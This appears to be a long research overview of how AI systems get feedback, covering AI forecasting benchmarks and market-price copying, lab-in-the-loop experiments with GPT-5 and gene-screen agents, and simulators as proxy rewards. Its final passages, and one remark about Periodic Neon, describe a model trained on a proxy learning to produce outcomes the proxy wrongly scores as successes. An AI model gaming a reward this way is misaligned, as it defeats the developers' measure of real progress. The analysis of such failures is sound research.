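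A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* makes the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the human score favors the humans, because that score is a crowd's median, which usually beats most members of the crowd. This matters less for Cassi's system, which also combines several models.

The Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Even after the superforecasters submit their forecasts, the Institute must wait for the questions to resolve.

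Much of the objection does not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals are current, answer the same questions as the bots and can confer. In July, Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus as showing that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of the results available then but not of the spring and summer seasons. Good Judgment still objects that these questions resolve within months, and adds that ForecastBench has few of the new geopolitical problems Good Judgment's clients ask about. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, differ little from dataset questions.

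A more serious problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In earlier results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score on market questions by submitting that price unchanged:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
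| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| The newer price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The simple models do little better than answering 50% every time when they have no news or market prices, and when given the market price they do worse than copying it would. Superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that 36% was "about right".

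Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, while none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters saw, but the test uses the newer price from the due date. Even a system that copied the older price exactly would be expected to lose this test. The comparison with the older price is less harsh, but 204 of 273 leaderboard entries still scored no better than a system that copied it.

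Without the correction, Cassi's system beat the due-date price (p = 0.004), and so did the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for both because others had already singled them out. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the Institute singled out Cassi for its high score on largely the same questions, so its selection may still be partly due to luck. No system has clearly beaten the market, but the best ones can't all be merely copying it, because copying would put them almost six points below Cassi's score.

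Good Judgment cites another test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. A system that takes its forecasts from the market still needs others to do the forecasting that moves the price. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%, although one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill.

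### What produced the gains

Most of the documented improvement in AI forecasting came from sources other than training on outcomes. If AI systems had caught up mainly through such training, slow feedback would have limited how fast they improved.

Metaculus runs a set of bots with the same instructions but different models, which isolates the effect of the model. In spring 2026 it tested eight models with two amounts of reasoning. All eight scored higher when they reasoned for longer, an improvement that required no training on resolved forecasts. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with extra reasoning and 4.6 without.

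*AI forecasting in 2026*, which brings together 11 Metaculus analyses, also estimates the effect of a *scaffold*, the software that runs searches for a model, requests several forecasts and combines them. In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points. Leading models improved by about 0.9 points a month, so this lead was equal to about nine months of progress in the models. Scaffolds used to matter less. A simple bot came second of 96 in Q2 2025, but the best simple bot came 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

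These estimates can explain most of the narrowing of the gap in FutureEval. Nine months at 0.9 points a month gives about 8 points, and a good scaffold adds 5 to 11, for a total of 13 to 19. The bot team gained 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. The comparison is rough, since the questions changed and the 2025 score could be off by more than 8 points either way.

Pooling forecasts also improves scores, but it can't explain the change, because Metaculus already used a team of ten bots in 2025. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers a team's score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

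Some systems do use outcomes. The table covers those with public information about their methods, plus the two large developers.

| System | Live result | Disclosed method | Training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | Above superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions | Writes sub-questions, searches, and has one model review the forecasts of several | None disclosed |
| GreeneiBot2 | First in FutureEval, spring 2026 | Several news and web searches, commercial models, repeated forecasts | None disclosed |
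| nostreambot | 11th in the same tournament, the best open-source bot | Median of several leading models | None disclosed |
| Torchcast | Top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard | Several agents, using its own and commercial models | Trains some models, but hasn't disclosed how |
| Mantic | Fourth in FutureEval, spring 2026 | An experimental ensemble of four models, one trained on outcomes | Yes, but perhaps not in the live system |
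| Foresight-32B | First on ProphetArena's live sports questions | The replay-trained model of Turtel and colleagues | Yes |
| xAI and Google DeepMind | Statistically level with superforecasters | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Training on outcomes helps smaller models. In a backtest, Mantic used it to raise the score of an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights from 38.6 to 45.8 points, level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But Cassi and GreeneiBot2 reached the top without disclosing any such training, so there is no sign that it was necessary. The companies behind the leading commercial models may, however, have trained them on forecasting questions, in which case some of the benefit that appears to come from better general models could come from training on outcomes.

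Developers also use outcomes to improve these systems themselves. Two thirds of the prizewinners surveyed in fall 2025 reviewed their bots' reasoning or worst mistakes by hand. More than half of the participants found MiniBench, a series of questions that resolve quickly, useful for trying out changes. Many developers apply *Platt scaling*, a formula fitted to past outcomes that makes every forecast more or less extreme. In a Metaculus analysis, this improved Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Platt scaling needs far fewer outcomes than training a model because it adjusts two numbers instead of billions.

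Using people's predictions instead of waiting for outcomes was less successful. Metaculus optimized a model's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to the Metaculus community's predictions. On about 350 live questions, the model averaged 2.76 points with the new instructions and 4.71 with the old ones. A model can learn less from a crowd as it approaches the crowd's accuracy, so outcomes may matter more for further progress than they did for catching up.

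The amount of research a system can do may also explain part of the gain. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville, who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says a model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. People often rely on judgment when they don't have time for analysis, so a system that can do the analysis needs less judgment.

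### Conditional and causal questions

The evidence for parity comes from questions about whether something will happen, but decision-makers often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. Experts at the institute believe models have improved since but still trail the best superforecasters.

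Feedback on conditional questions is scarce as well as slow. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, about nine out of ten questions never get an answer, so a developer needs ten times as many to get the same number of results as from unconditional questions.

Causal questions are even harder. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy will be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A weak economy might help the Democrats win and then persist. The correct probability of a weak economy given a Democratic win would then be high even if the election result had no effect on the economy. Nobody can observe the same year with the other election result, so the causal question never resolves.

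Alexander describes a possible method in which the forecaster considers combinations of background facts, such as whether the economy was already weak, and within each one changes only the election result. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but a model could work through them at a higher cost. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

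*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), by researchers at the Institute, tests such forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations compete. The researchers give a model a report on a game in progress, ask what will happen in it and then let the game continue. They can also create pairs of games that differ in one deliberate change to see its effect.

A later paper, *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026), uses the game to test 24 models on conditional questions. Each model reads a report of about 4,900 tokens on the five civilizations, their relations and past events. The researchers played eight games to turn 60, then continued each 1,000 times to turn 210. If a city falls in 700 of a game's 1,000 continuations, its chance of falling is about 70%. For a conditional question, one can count only the continuations in which the condition came true.

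This removes most of the noise of a single real outcome. In the earlier calculation, distinguishing a 70% forecast from a 60% one took about 340 independent real events. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error of a 70% chance is only 1.4 percentage points, so one question is enough. If the condition comes true in only 100 of them, the standard error rises to 4.6 points, which is still small enough to detect large mistakes.

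Freeciv has fixed rules and a complete written report, so a good score in the game doesn't show that a model can predict the effect of a real tax. The game is more useful for comparing types of question. If a model forecasts events in Freeciv well but misjudges the effects of changing one thing, its policy advice probably has the same weakness, which nobody could measure directly there.

### Forecasts of AI progress

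According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year.

Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so a single miss is weak evidence of bias. A long run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, although the misses may share a cause, such as AI research as a whole moving faster than expected. Alexander notes that some experts doubt there is a special problem. One forecast of AI progress also held up fairly well. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend on ForecastBench and estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. It announced likely parity four months before that date, well within the range it had given.

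Live testing is even less useful for forecasts of rare events decades away. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which leading models forecast catastrophic risks from AI. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Success on questions that resolve within weeks offers only indirect support for forecasts like these, and each forecast can eventually be checked against only one outcome. The Freeciv study includes a separate set of questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less, but an event with a 0.3% chance would still occur only about three times in 1,000 continuations.

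## Laboratory experiments as the source of feedback

A forecaster has to wait for an outcome, but a laboratory can produce one on demand if someone pays for the experiment. In a *lab-in-the-loop* arrangement, a model proposes experiments, a laboratory runs them, and the results guide the next proposals. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a large project of this kind that connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

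The goal was to make protein cheaply without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the liquid, called lysate, that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They then add DNA encoding the protein they want, along with ingredients that supply energy and building blocks and control the acidity. Dozens of ingredients interact, so even experts find it hard to predict which mixture will give the most protein for the money. The test protein glows green, and its brightness shows how much a mixture has made.

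### One cycle, step by step

Each cycle went as follows:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-5 designed experiments for a plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each. The other wells held controls and known amounts of the protein for comparison.
2. **Validity check.** Software rejected any design with unavailable ingredients, impossible volumes or missing controls. GPT-5 wrote twice as many designs as the laboratory needed, because some failed this check.
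3. **Preparation.** People made up the stock solutions and loaded them into the machines.
4. **Execution.** Robot arms carried the plates between instruments that dispensed the ingredients.
5. **Reaction.** The plates usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours, or up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.
6. **Measurement.** An instrument measured the brightness of each well, and software converted it into grams of protein per litre.
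7. **Analysis.** GPT-5 received the results as a file, wrote a notebook entry on what they might mean, and designed the next plates.

Only the fifth step's length depends on the chemistry. The project ran six rounds of 20-hour reactions, which add up to about five days, but the work took six months. Smith and colleagues don't give a full breakdown of the remaining time, but they describe many sources of delay. Staff changed stock solutions that dispensed unevenly, ordered new ingredients, redesigned the DNA and improved the lysate. Other work also used the same instruments. Even the 20 hours were partly a choice, since some plates spent only six hours in a shaking incubator.

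In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) timed a smaller setup, in which Claude Opus 5.5 controlled one robot arm at an ordinary laboratory bench. The model took 21 minutes to pour a set amount of liquid the first time and under nine the third time, even though the target and the position of the cup had changed. Most of the time saved on repeated tasks came from less reasoning and programming, because the model reused programs it had already written. The last task, making an electrically conductive gel, took four hours, including two hours at 60°C that the recipe required and practice could not shorten.

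The robot also got feedback long before the gel was finished. After each step, the model recorded its estimate of what had happened and checked it against a balance, a camera or another instrument. In one task, it detected that liquid kept arriving after a pour had stopped, so it stored a rule to stop 0.8 grams early and later changed the margin to 1.2 grams. Such checks make it easier to find which step caused a failure.

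### Six rounds with GPT-5

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from general knowledge, with no results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, a rival group's paper, more detailed data, better lysate and DNA |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
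| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring rubric to select the designs |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the six rounds, or about 6,000 mixtures a round. Smith and colleagues give these totals for the whole project and count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds, or about 4,900 a round. By either count, GPT-5 could test thousands of mixtures at once but had only five opportunities to respond to the results. If the reaction had been the only delay, the same number of plates could have filled about 180 one-day rounds of two or three plates each.

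The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 deserves some of the credit, because it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients central to the earlier record before it saw the rival paper. But the biggest improvement came in round 3, when too many things changed at once to tell how much each one contributed.

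The published costs also suggest that the laboratory's standard settings contributed a large share of the improvement. The previous record mixture cost $1,676 a litre, and the new one works out at about $1,283. Around $328 of the $393 difference comes from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive components. The new mixture contains 25% lysate instead of 30%, and a little over half as much DNA. Those were the standard amounts in Ginkgo's procedure, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose them. If the yield and the other ingredients had stayed the same, these amounts would have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram and accounted for roughly half of the total improvement. However, the yield rose, even though using less lysate could easily have reduced it.

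Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot procedures, prepared the lysate, tested the dispensing by hand and decided when to give GPT-5 new tools. They also repeated the most promising reactions manually in small tubes, where they measured the record cost. GPT-5 made few serious mistakes, and only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, a unit conversion error left only sugar in the wells.

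OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a different test detected nine.

Smith and colleagues describe no change to GPT-5's weights. The model learned *in context*, by reading earlier results as part of its input. The researchers ran no comparison in which GPT-5 received false results or none, so the project can't show how much the 29,527 measurements helped beyond what GPT-5 already knew and what people improved.

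### Whether models use the results at all

Other researchers have tested this directly by hiding or scrambling the results of gene experiments. In these experiments, a biologist switches off one gene at a time in a batch of cells and looks for *hits*, the genes whose loss produces a particular effect. Cells have around 20,000 genes, so an agent that picks the right ones to test can save a lot of work.

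*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had a language model choose which genes to test in rounds, with earlier results in its input. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better than standard statistical methods. The improvement may have come from learning from the results, or only from the biology in the model's training data.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, distinguished between the two explanations by shuffling the results, so that the agent saw real measurements attached to the wrong genes. An agent that learns from results should do much worse with shuffled ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent averaged 53.1 hits with true results and 54.1 with shuffled results. Small open models didn't benefit from true results either. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on what they already knew.

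Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, found by contrast that a newer model did benefit from experimental results. Their agent chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, looking for genes that alter some visible feature of cells under a microscope. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little from seeing the results, but Sonnet 4.6 found 44% more such genes when it saw them than when it didn't. An agent that also kept a list of hypotheses and saw more detailed results found about 54% more.

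One reason for the difference between the two versions is that about 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed were real but missing from the list it had been given, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Software replaced many of Sonnet 4.5's unlisted genes with random choices, so the older model may have drawn sensible conclusions from the results but failed to act on them. Wainrib and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in other ways.

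The software also showed the model the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so this hint pointed the model towards promising families. Shuffled results would make the hint misleading, which may be why the agent found slightly fewer hits with them than with no results at all. The comparison with no results is therefore fairer than the one with shuffled results.

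In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested several of the latest models on 20 gene screens covering a much wider range of biology. They left the list of tested genes in the input and removed only the record of which ones had been hits. Their score is the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random choice. The table also includes the two earlier studies.

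| Model | Measure | Without true results | With true results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hits | 54.1 (shuffled) | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits | 20.1 (none) | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hits | 20.4 (none), 18.4 (shuffled) | 29.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | Hits relative to chance | 3.65 (none) | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hits relative to chance | 4.38 (none) | 4.71 |

Every model that Edwards and colleagues tested this way did better with the results, but the gains in the table are only 8% to 10%. Results probably helped Wainrib and colleagues' agent more because general knowledge was less useful in that setting. Without results, Sonnet 4.6 did less than twice as well as random choice, while Gemini did more than four times as well as random choice on the broader set of screens.

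The three studies may also understate the value of feedback. All of them replayed archived experiments, and the 20 test screens date from after 2021, so a current model may have been trained on the papers that reported the hits. It would then score well without feedback and have less to learn from it. Feedback could help more in a new experiment.

Some developers avoid relying on the language model for this step. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that passes both prior knowledge and new results through a separate statistical model, which makes their effect easier to measure.

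### Putting laboratory results into the weights

A developer can train a model on laboratory results in two main ways. The model can learn to predict measurements from descriptions of experiments, much as it first learned to predict text. Or it can propose an experiment and receive the measured outcome as its reward.

Smith and colleagues believe their laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. The number of training updates it would allow depends on what counts as an attempt. GPT-5 designed whole plates, so if each plate is one attempt, the 480 plates would provide 480 rewards, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used in a single update. If each mixture is an attempt, the 29,527 mixtures would be enough for about 58 updates of that size.

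Archives give models far more practice, as they do in forecasting. Edwards and colleagues collected 1,349 past gene screens and used them to train a small model called AssayFormer to choose genes. A screen usually tests nearly every gene, so the archive already contains the result of almost any choice the model might make. The model can therefore run a ten-round campaign by looking up results, and repeat it as often as needed. The archive also shows what the model would have found if it had chosen other genes.

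AssayFormer first learned to predict hits from partial results, then trained on full campaigns with GRPO. The reward counted only hits beyond those that a version without access to the results would have found, so the model earned credit for adapting to results but not for picking genes that are hits in almost every screen. GRPO training raised its score from 3.83 to 4.83, and the model did worse when a plain score for hits replaced this reward.

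AssayFormer has only about 4 million weights, yet it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 4.81. The language models did well in the first few rounds, when general knowledge matters most, and then levelled off. AssayFormer started more slowly but kept improving as results came in. When Gemini chose the genes to test in the first three rounds and AssayFormer chose them in the other seven, the score rose to 5.67. This combination found 28% of all hits after testing about 5% of the genes.

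Edwards and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on the same archive. At least in this first attempt, most of the improvement came from imitating a better model, the larger GLM-5.1. Imitating its campaigns raised the score from 2.65 to 3.56, and reward training then raised it only to 3.69.

AssayFormer kept improving as it was trained on more past screens, with no sign of levelling off, but making the model nearly 40 times larger hardly helped. The number of different experiments therefore seems to be what limits learning how to adapt. The 29,527 mixtures in the GPT-5 project could not replace different experiments because they all concern the same question about one protein, much as thousands of forecasting questions can depend on the same election. Nobody has yet tested AssayFormer in a live laboratory, where repeated measurements of the same gene can disagree.

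### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs wants to train AI using experiments as the reward, in place of the human preferences used to train ChatGPT. Co-founder Liam Fedus says in Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* that experiment "becomes our reward function for our agents". Fedus helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and his co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, led materials research at Google DeepMind. The company started with $300 million in seed funding, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*.

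The fullest recent account of the work at Liam Fedus's company is a Chinese article from 机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) (roughly, "ChatGPT co-creator Liam Fedus: after mathematics, AI should go to the laboratory"). The company combines language models, physics simulations and a laboratory in Menlo Park, California, that runs many experiments at once. Fedus chose to work on materials because experiments on them are fairly quick, the measurements are reasonably clear, and good simulators exist for many of them.

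In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion weights and was trained further on data from the company's laboratory. Neon interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. When X-rays hit a crystal, they bounce off its layers of atoms and produce peaks at angles that depend on the distance between the layers. The pattern therefore shows which crystals a sample contains, although the peaks overlap if it contains several. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

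Neon speeds up analysis but doesn't choose experiments. It could still matter a great deal for training, because a recipe can't be rewarded until a person or model has read the pattern to tell whether the furnace made the intended material. An accurate analysis model could score thousands of recipes proposed by a second model. However, the second model could also learn to propose recipes whose samples the analysis model wrongly scores as successes.

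### What an archive leaves out

Fedus argues that a company can't learn materials science from published papers alone. According to 机器之心, Fedus says that two groups may run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that a phrase like "we synthesized this material" can leave out a million details that might matter. Published papers also contain hardly any negative results.

Leaving failed experiments out of training data does more harm than simply having less data. Suppose chemists try 1,000 recipes and 100 of them work. If journals publish 90 of the successes and ten of the failures, nine in ten recipes in a model's training data will work, when the real rate is one in ten. The data will also contain very few examples of what separates a good recipe from a bad one. A laboratory that records every result avoids these problems. In round 5 of the GPT-5 project, mixtures with the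 cheap additive spermidine had a median yield almost twice as high as those without it, a comparison that was possible only because the laboratory also kept the results from poor mixtures.

Even that comparison doesn't prove that spermidine helps, because GPT-5 chose the mixtures and may have added spermidine mostly to those that were already good. Testing the same mixture with and without spermidine would settle the question. Smith and colleagues say GPT-5's explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

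AI results can also be hard to reproduce. When Gupta and colleagues reran the public code for Roohani and colleagues' agent, it found about 32 hits on one dataset, compared with the 61 reported in the original paper. They suspect that the language model's provider had updated the model in the meantime.

*Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of learning from archived experiments. The researchers ran no new experiments and trained a model on 155 existing recordings of xenobots, tiny clusters of frog cells that swim on their own. In each recording, a xenobot had received one electrical pulse lasting between one second and five and a half minutes. The model takes an instruction such as "bring the creature to a stop" and picks a pulse length.

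Writing a precise definition for every possible instruction would have taken too long, so the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge. It received plots of each xenobot's movement before and after the pulse, but not the pulse length, and rated how well the behaviour matched each of 176 instructions. Its ratings agreed well with direct measurements when the plots showed the relevant information. In one test, a model trained only on these ratings chose the right pulse for all 26 new instructions, though the test was made easier because the right answer was always either the longest or the shortest pulse.

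Long pulses seem to stop xenobots. None of the 22 that received pulses of 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes, compared with 17 of the 19 that received the longest pulses. But the archive has no recordings of xenobots that received no pulse, and the xenobots given the shortest pulses were faster to begin with. Le and colleagues therefore make no claim about how a pulse compares with no pulse.

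They tried to create the missing comparison by marking imaginary pulses in the footage from before the real ones. One standard kind of analysis then found a significant effect in more than 20% of cases in each direction, although no pulse had been given and the expected rate of false alarms was 5%. The xenobots' behaviour drifts so much over tens of minutes that almost any treatment would have appeared to have an effect. A model rewarded on the basis of such an analysis would learn from effects that don't exist, and more recordings without a control group would not correct this.

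Fast measurements can also favour the wrong candidates. GPT-5's mixtures were first tested in small wells, where less oxygen reaches the liquid than in tubes. Among six of the best mixtures listed by Smith and colleagues, the two that made the cheapest protein in tubes had the lowest yields in the wells. The team deliberately chose a varied selection to retest. If it had retested only the mixtures with the highest yields in the wells, it might have missed the record.

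### Experiments or understanding as the bottleneck

Fedus thinks experiments are indispensable. Even a system that had read every paper and run every simulation would be left with several explanations that fit everything known, and it would need a real experiment to choose between them. This seems to conflict with another view of his, which comes from running a laboratory. Soon after Periodic set up a small one, its scientists and engineers said they couldn't make sense of all the data and needed help.

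The two views are compatible because they concern different parts of the cycle. Robots can raise the number of results per day until people become the slowest step, and each round then waits for someone to interpret the previous results. Something similar happened at Ginkgo, where GPT-5 suggested so many new ingredients in its notebook entries that the staff asked it to rank them. Better models can remove this kind of wait, but labs still have to run the next experiment.

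Fedus gives no figures for the overload at Periodic, but the timing of the GPT-5 project suggests how much faster laboratory work could go. The reactions took about five days of the six-month project, so the same six rounds could in principle have gone more than 30 times faster before reaction time became the limit. That would have required enough instruments to run each round's plates at once, and no pauses to fix the lysate. The project did speed up, with the last three rounds taking only two months.

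Once those delays are gone, a laboratory can sometimes save more time by choosing a faster process, such as making protein without living cells. Ginkgo grew its bacteria in advance and froze the lysate, so no round had to wait for cells to grow. But the results apply directly only to cell-free production, so a company that wants to make a protein inside living cells still has to test it there.

Growth sets a minimum time for experiments on living cells. Many human cells divide about once a day in the laboratory, so a single cell needs about 20 days to become a million, however many incubators the laboratory has. Starting with a thousand cells, if the experiment can be done that way, would halve the wait to about ten days. To spend less time waiting than that, the laboratory has to find an earlier sign of the result or use a simulation to choose which experiments to run.

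## Faster stand-ins: simulators and learned predictors of results

A *proxy reward* is a faster, cheaper measurement that a developer uses in place of the outcome that matters. Drug trials use surrogate endpoints such as blood pressure, and forecasting uses research rubrics. In laboratory science and AI research, the proxy is usually a physical simulator, which calculates the expected result from the laws of nature, or a learned predictor, which estimates it from past results. A model can train on thousands of proxy rewards while the laboratory tests only a few of its proposals. Those tests confirm the best proposals and show where the proxy is wrong, so the developer can correct it.

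### What density functional theory leaves out

The standard simulator for new materials is density functional theory, or DFT, which calculates the energy of one arrangement of atoms at absolute zero. It uses the density of electrons at each point in space and an approximate formula for how the electrons affect one another. An exact calculation would have to track every electron in relation to all the others, which takes far too much computing for most materials.

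Researchers judge whether a compound is stable by comparing its energy with that of every mixture of other compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. The lowest energies form the *convex hull*. A compound on the hull is stable, whereas one above it could lower its energy by breaking up into others.

A compound on the hull may still be impossible to make, because the calculation leaves out the effects of heat and whether any reaction would produce the compound. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule that anything on or close to the hull can be made. Chemists had made only 53% of the compounds that passed, although some of the others may be possible to make but untried. The rule also excluded a fifth of the compounds that chemists had made.

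In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together the ingredients for each of 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Six formed the predicted structure, and only three of those were new compounds. Ten formed a disordered version, in which two elements randomly share positions that DFT had assigned to one element each. Most of the rest separated into several substances.

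Heat favours this kind of disorder. At 1,000°C, having two elements share positions equally at random stabilises a compound by about 0.076 electronvolts per atom involved, which is more than the margin by which the databases rated any of the 34 compounds stable. A separate model can estimate the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It gave more than 50% for nine of the ten disordered compounds and at most 20% for the three new ones, so using it as an extra filter would have avoided many of the failed attempts.

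More thorough calculations also shorten the list. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) started with 894 materials that earlier work had reported as stable, of which 603 were distinct. Comparing these with a complete set of competing compounds left 298. Checking that the atoms stay in place when they vibrate left 166, and more accurate energies and further criteria left 25.

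Even laboratory results can be wrong. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an automated laboratory that reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Other researchers re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that none were new and about two thirds were probably already-known, disordered versions of the target compounds. The laboratory's team later revised the count to 36 of 57 and explained that the targets had been new to its prediction software.

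### From 68,000 candidates to a few superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, a system that looks for new superconductors by combining a neural network trained on 125 million atomic structures with a language model that searches the scientific literature. It screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU-hours, about 0.04 GPU-seconds each, and proposed 68,000 superconductors.

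The screening is this fast because the network predicts DFT's results without running DFT, so its errors add to DFT's own. The network's predicted critical temperatures differ from calculated values by about 1 kelvin on average, but they can differ more from measured ones. For Zr₃ScRe₈, the best of the new materials, the network predicted more than 9 kelvin and the measured value was 6.5.

Li and colleagues highlight four new superconductors that they made and confirmed, and two close relatives of one of them also superconduct. Another target, Zr₂VRe₃, formed as predicted but hardly superconducted. Li and colleagues attribute this to the magnetism of its vanadium atoms, which the DFT training data did not explicitly include. Six successes out of seven is a high rate, but all seven compounds are rich in rhenium and similar to known superconductors, so they are weak evidence about the rest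 of the 68,000. In July 2026, *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026; roughly, "Scholars use AI to predict superconductors; four made and confirmed") still gave the number confirmed as four and reported that many candidates remained to be explored.

The gap is wider in Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, where AI agents look for electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. A material counts as a discovery if calculations show that it is stable, stiff enough and has the right thermal and electrical properties. The best model listed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averages 4.0 discoveries a run. Seven models together found more than 500 materials, but only one of the materials came with a plausible recipe for making it.

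That one recipe has passed only another proxy test, in which a language model grades recipes against criteria written by experts. The model rated 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes and all of Kimi K3's as critically flawed. When the recipe is bad, the computed score gives a laboratory very little help in getting started, although a chemist might find a better recipe and make the material.

### How false positives fill a laboratory

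Suppose a predictor screens a million candidates, of which 100 are good. It passes all 100, but also 1% of the bad ones, which is another 9,999. The laboratory therefore receives 10,099 candidates, of which about one in 101 is good. Testing them in random order takes about 100 experiments on average to find the first good one, and nearly all 10,099 to find every one. At $300 per experiment, testing all 10,099 costs about $3 million, compared with $300 million to test the original million.

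| Screening | Candidates left | Experiments per good candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| One predictor, 1% false positives | 10,099 | 101 |
| One predictor, 0.1% false positives | 1,100 | 11 |
| Two predictors, 1% each, unrelated mistakes | 200 | 2 |
| Two predictors, 1% each, identical mistakes | 10,099 | 101 |

A second predictor is therefore valuable only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two networks trained on DFT data will probably both miss the effects of heat, so a filter for disorder is more useful than a second estimate of the same energy. Larger searches also produce more false leads. According to *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026), neural networks have extended stability checks to about a billion materials, and at that scale a 1% false-positive rate produces ten million false leads.

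### When the proxy score rises and the outcome doesn't

Screening applies a proxy to a fixed list of candidates, but training changes the list, because the model learns to produce whatever earns a reward. In the example, 99 of every 100 candidates that pass are bad. A model that learned to produce all passing candidates equally often would have a perfect proxy score, but only 1% of its proposals would be good. That is a hundred times the rate for random proposals, but training on the proxy could not raise it further. If some bad candidates also score higher than the good ones, further training makes the model produce more of them, and its real success rate falls.

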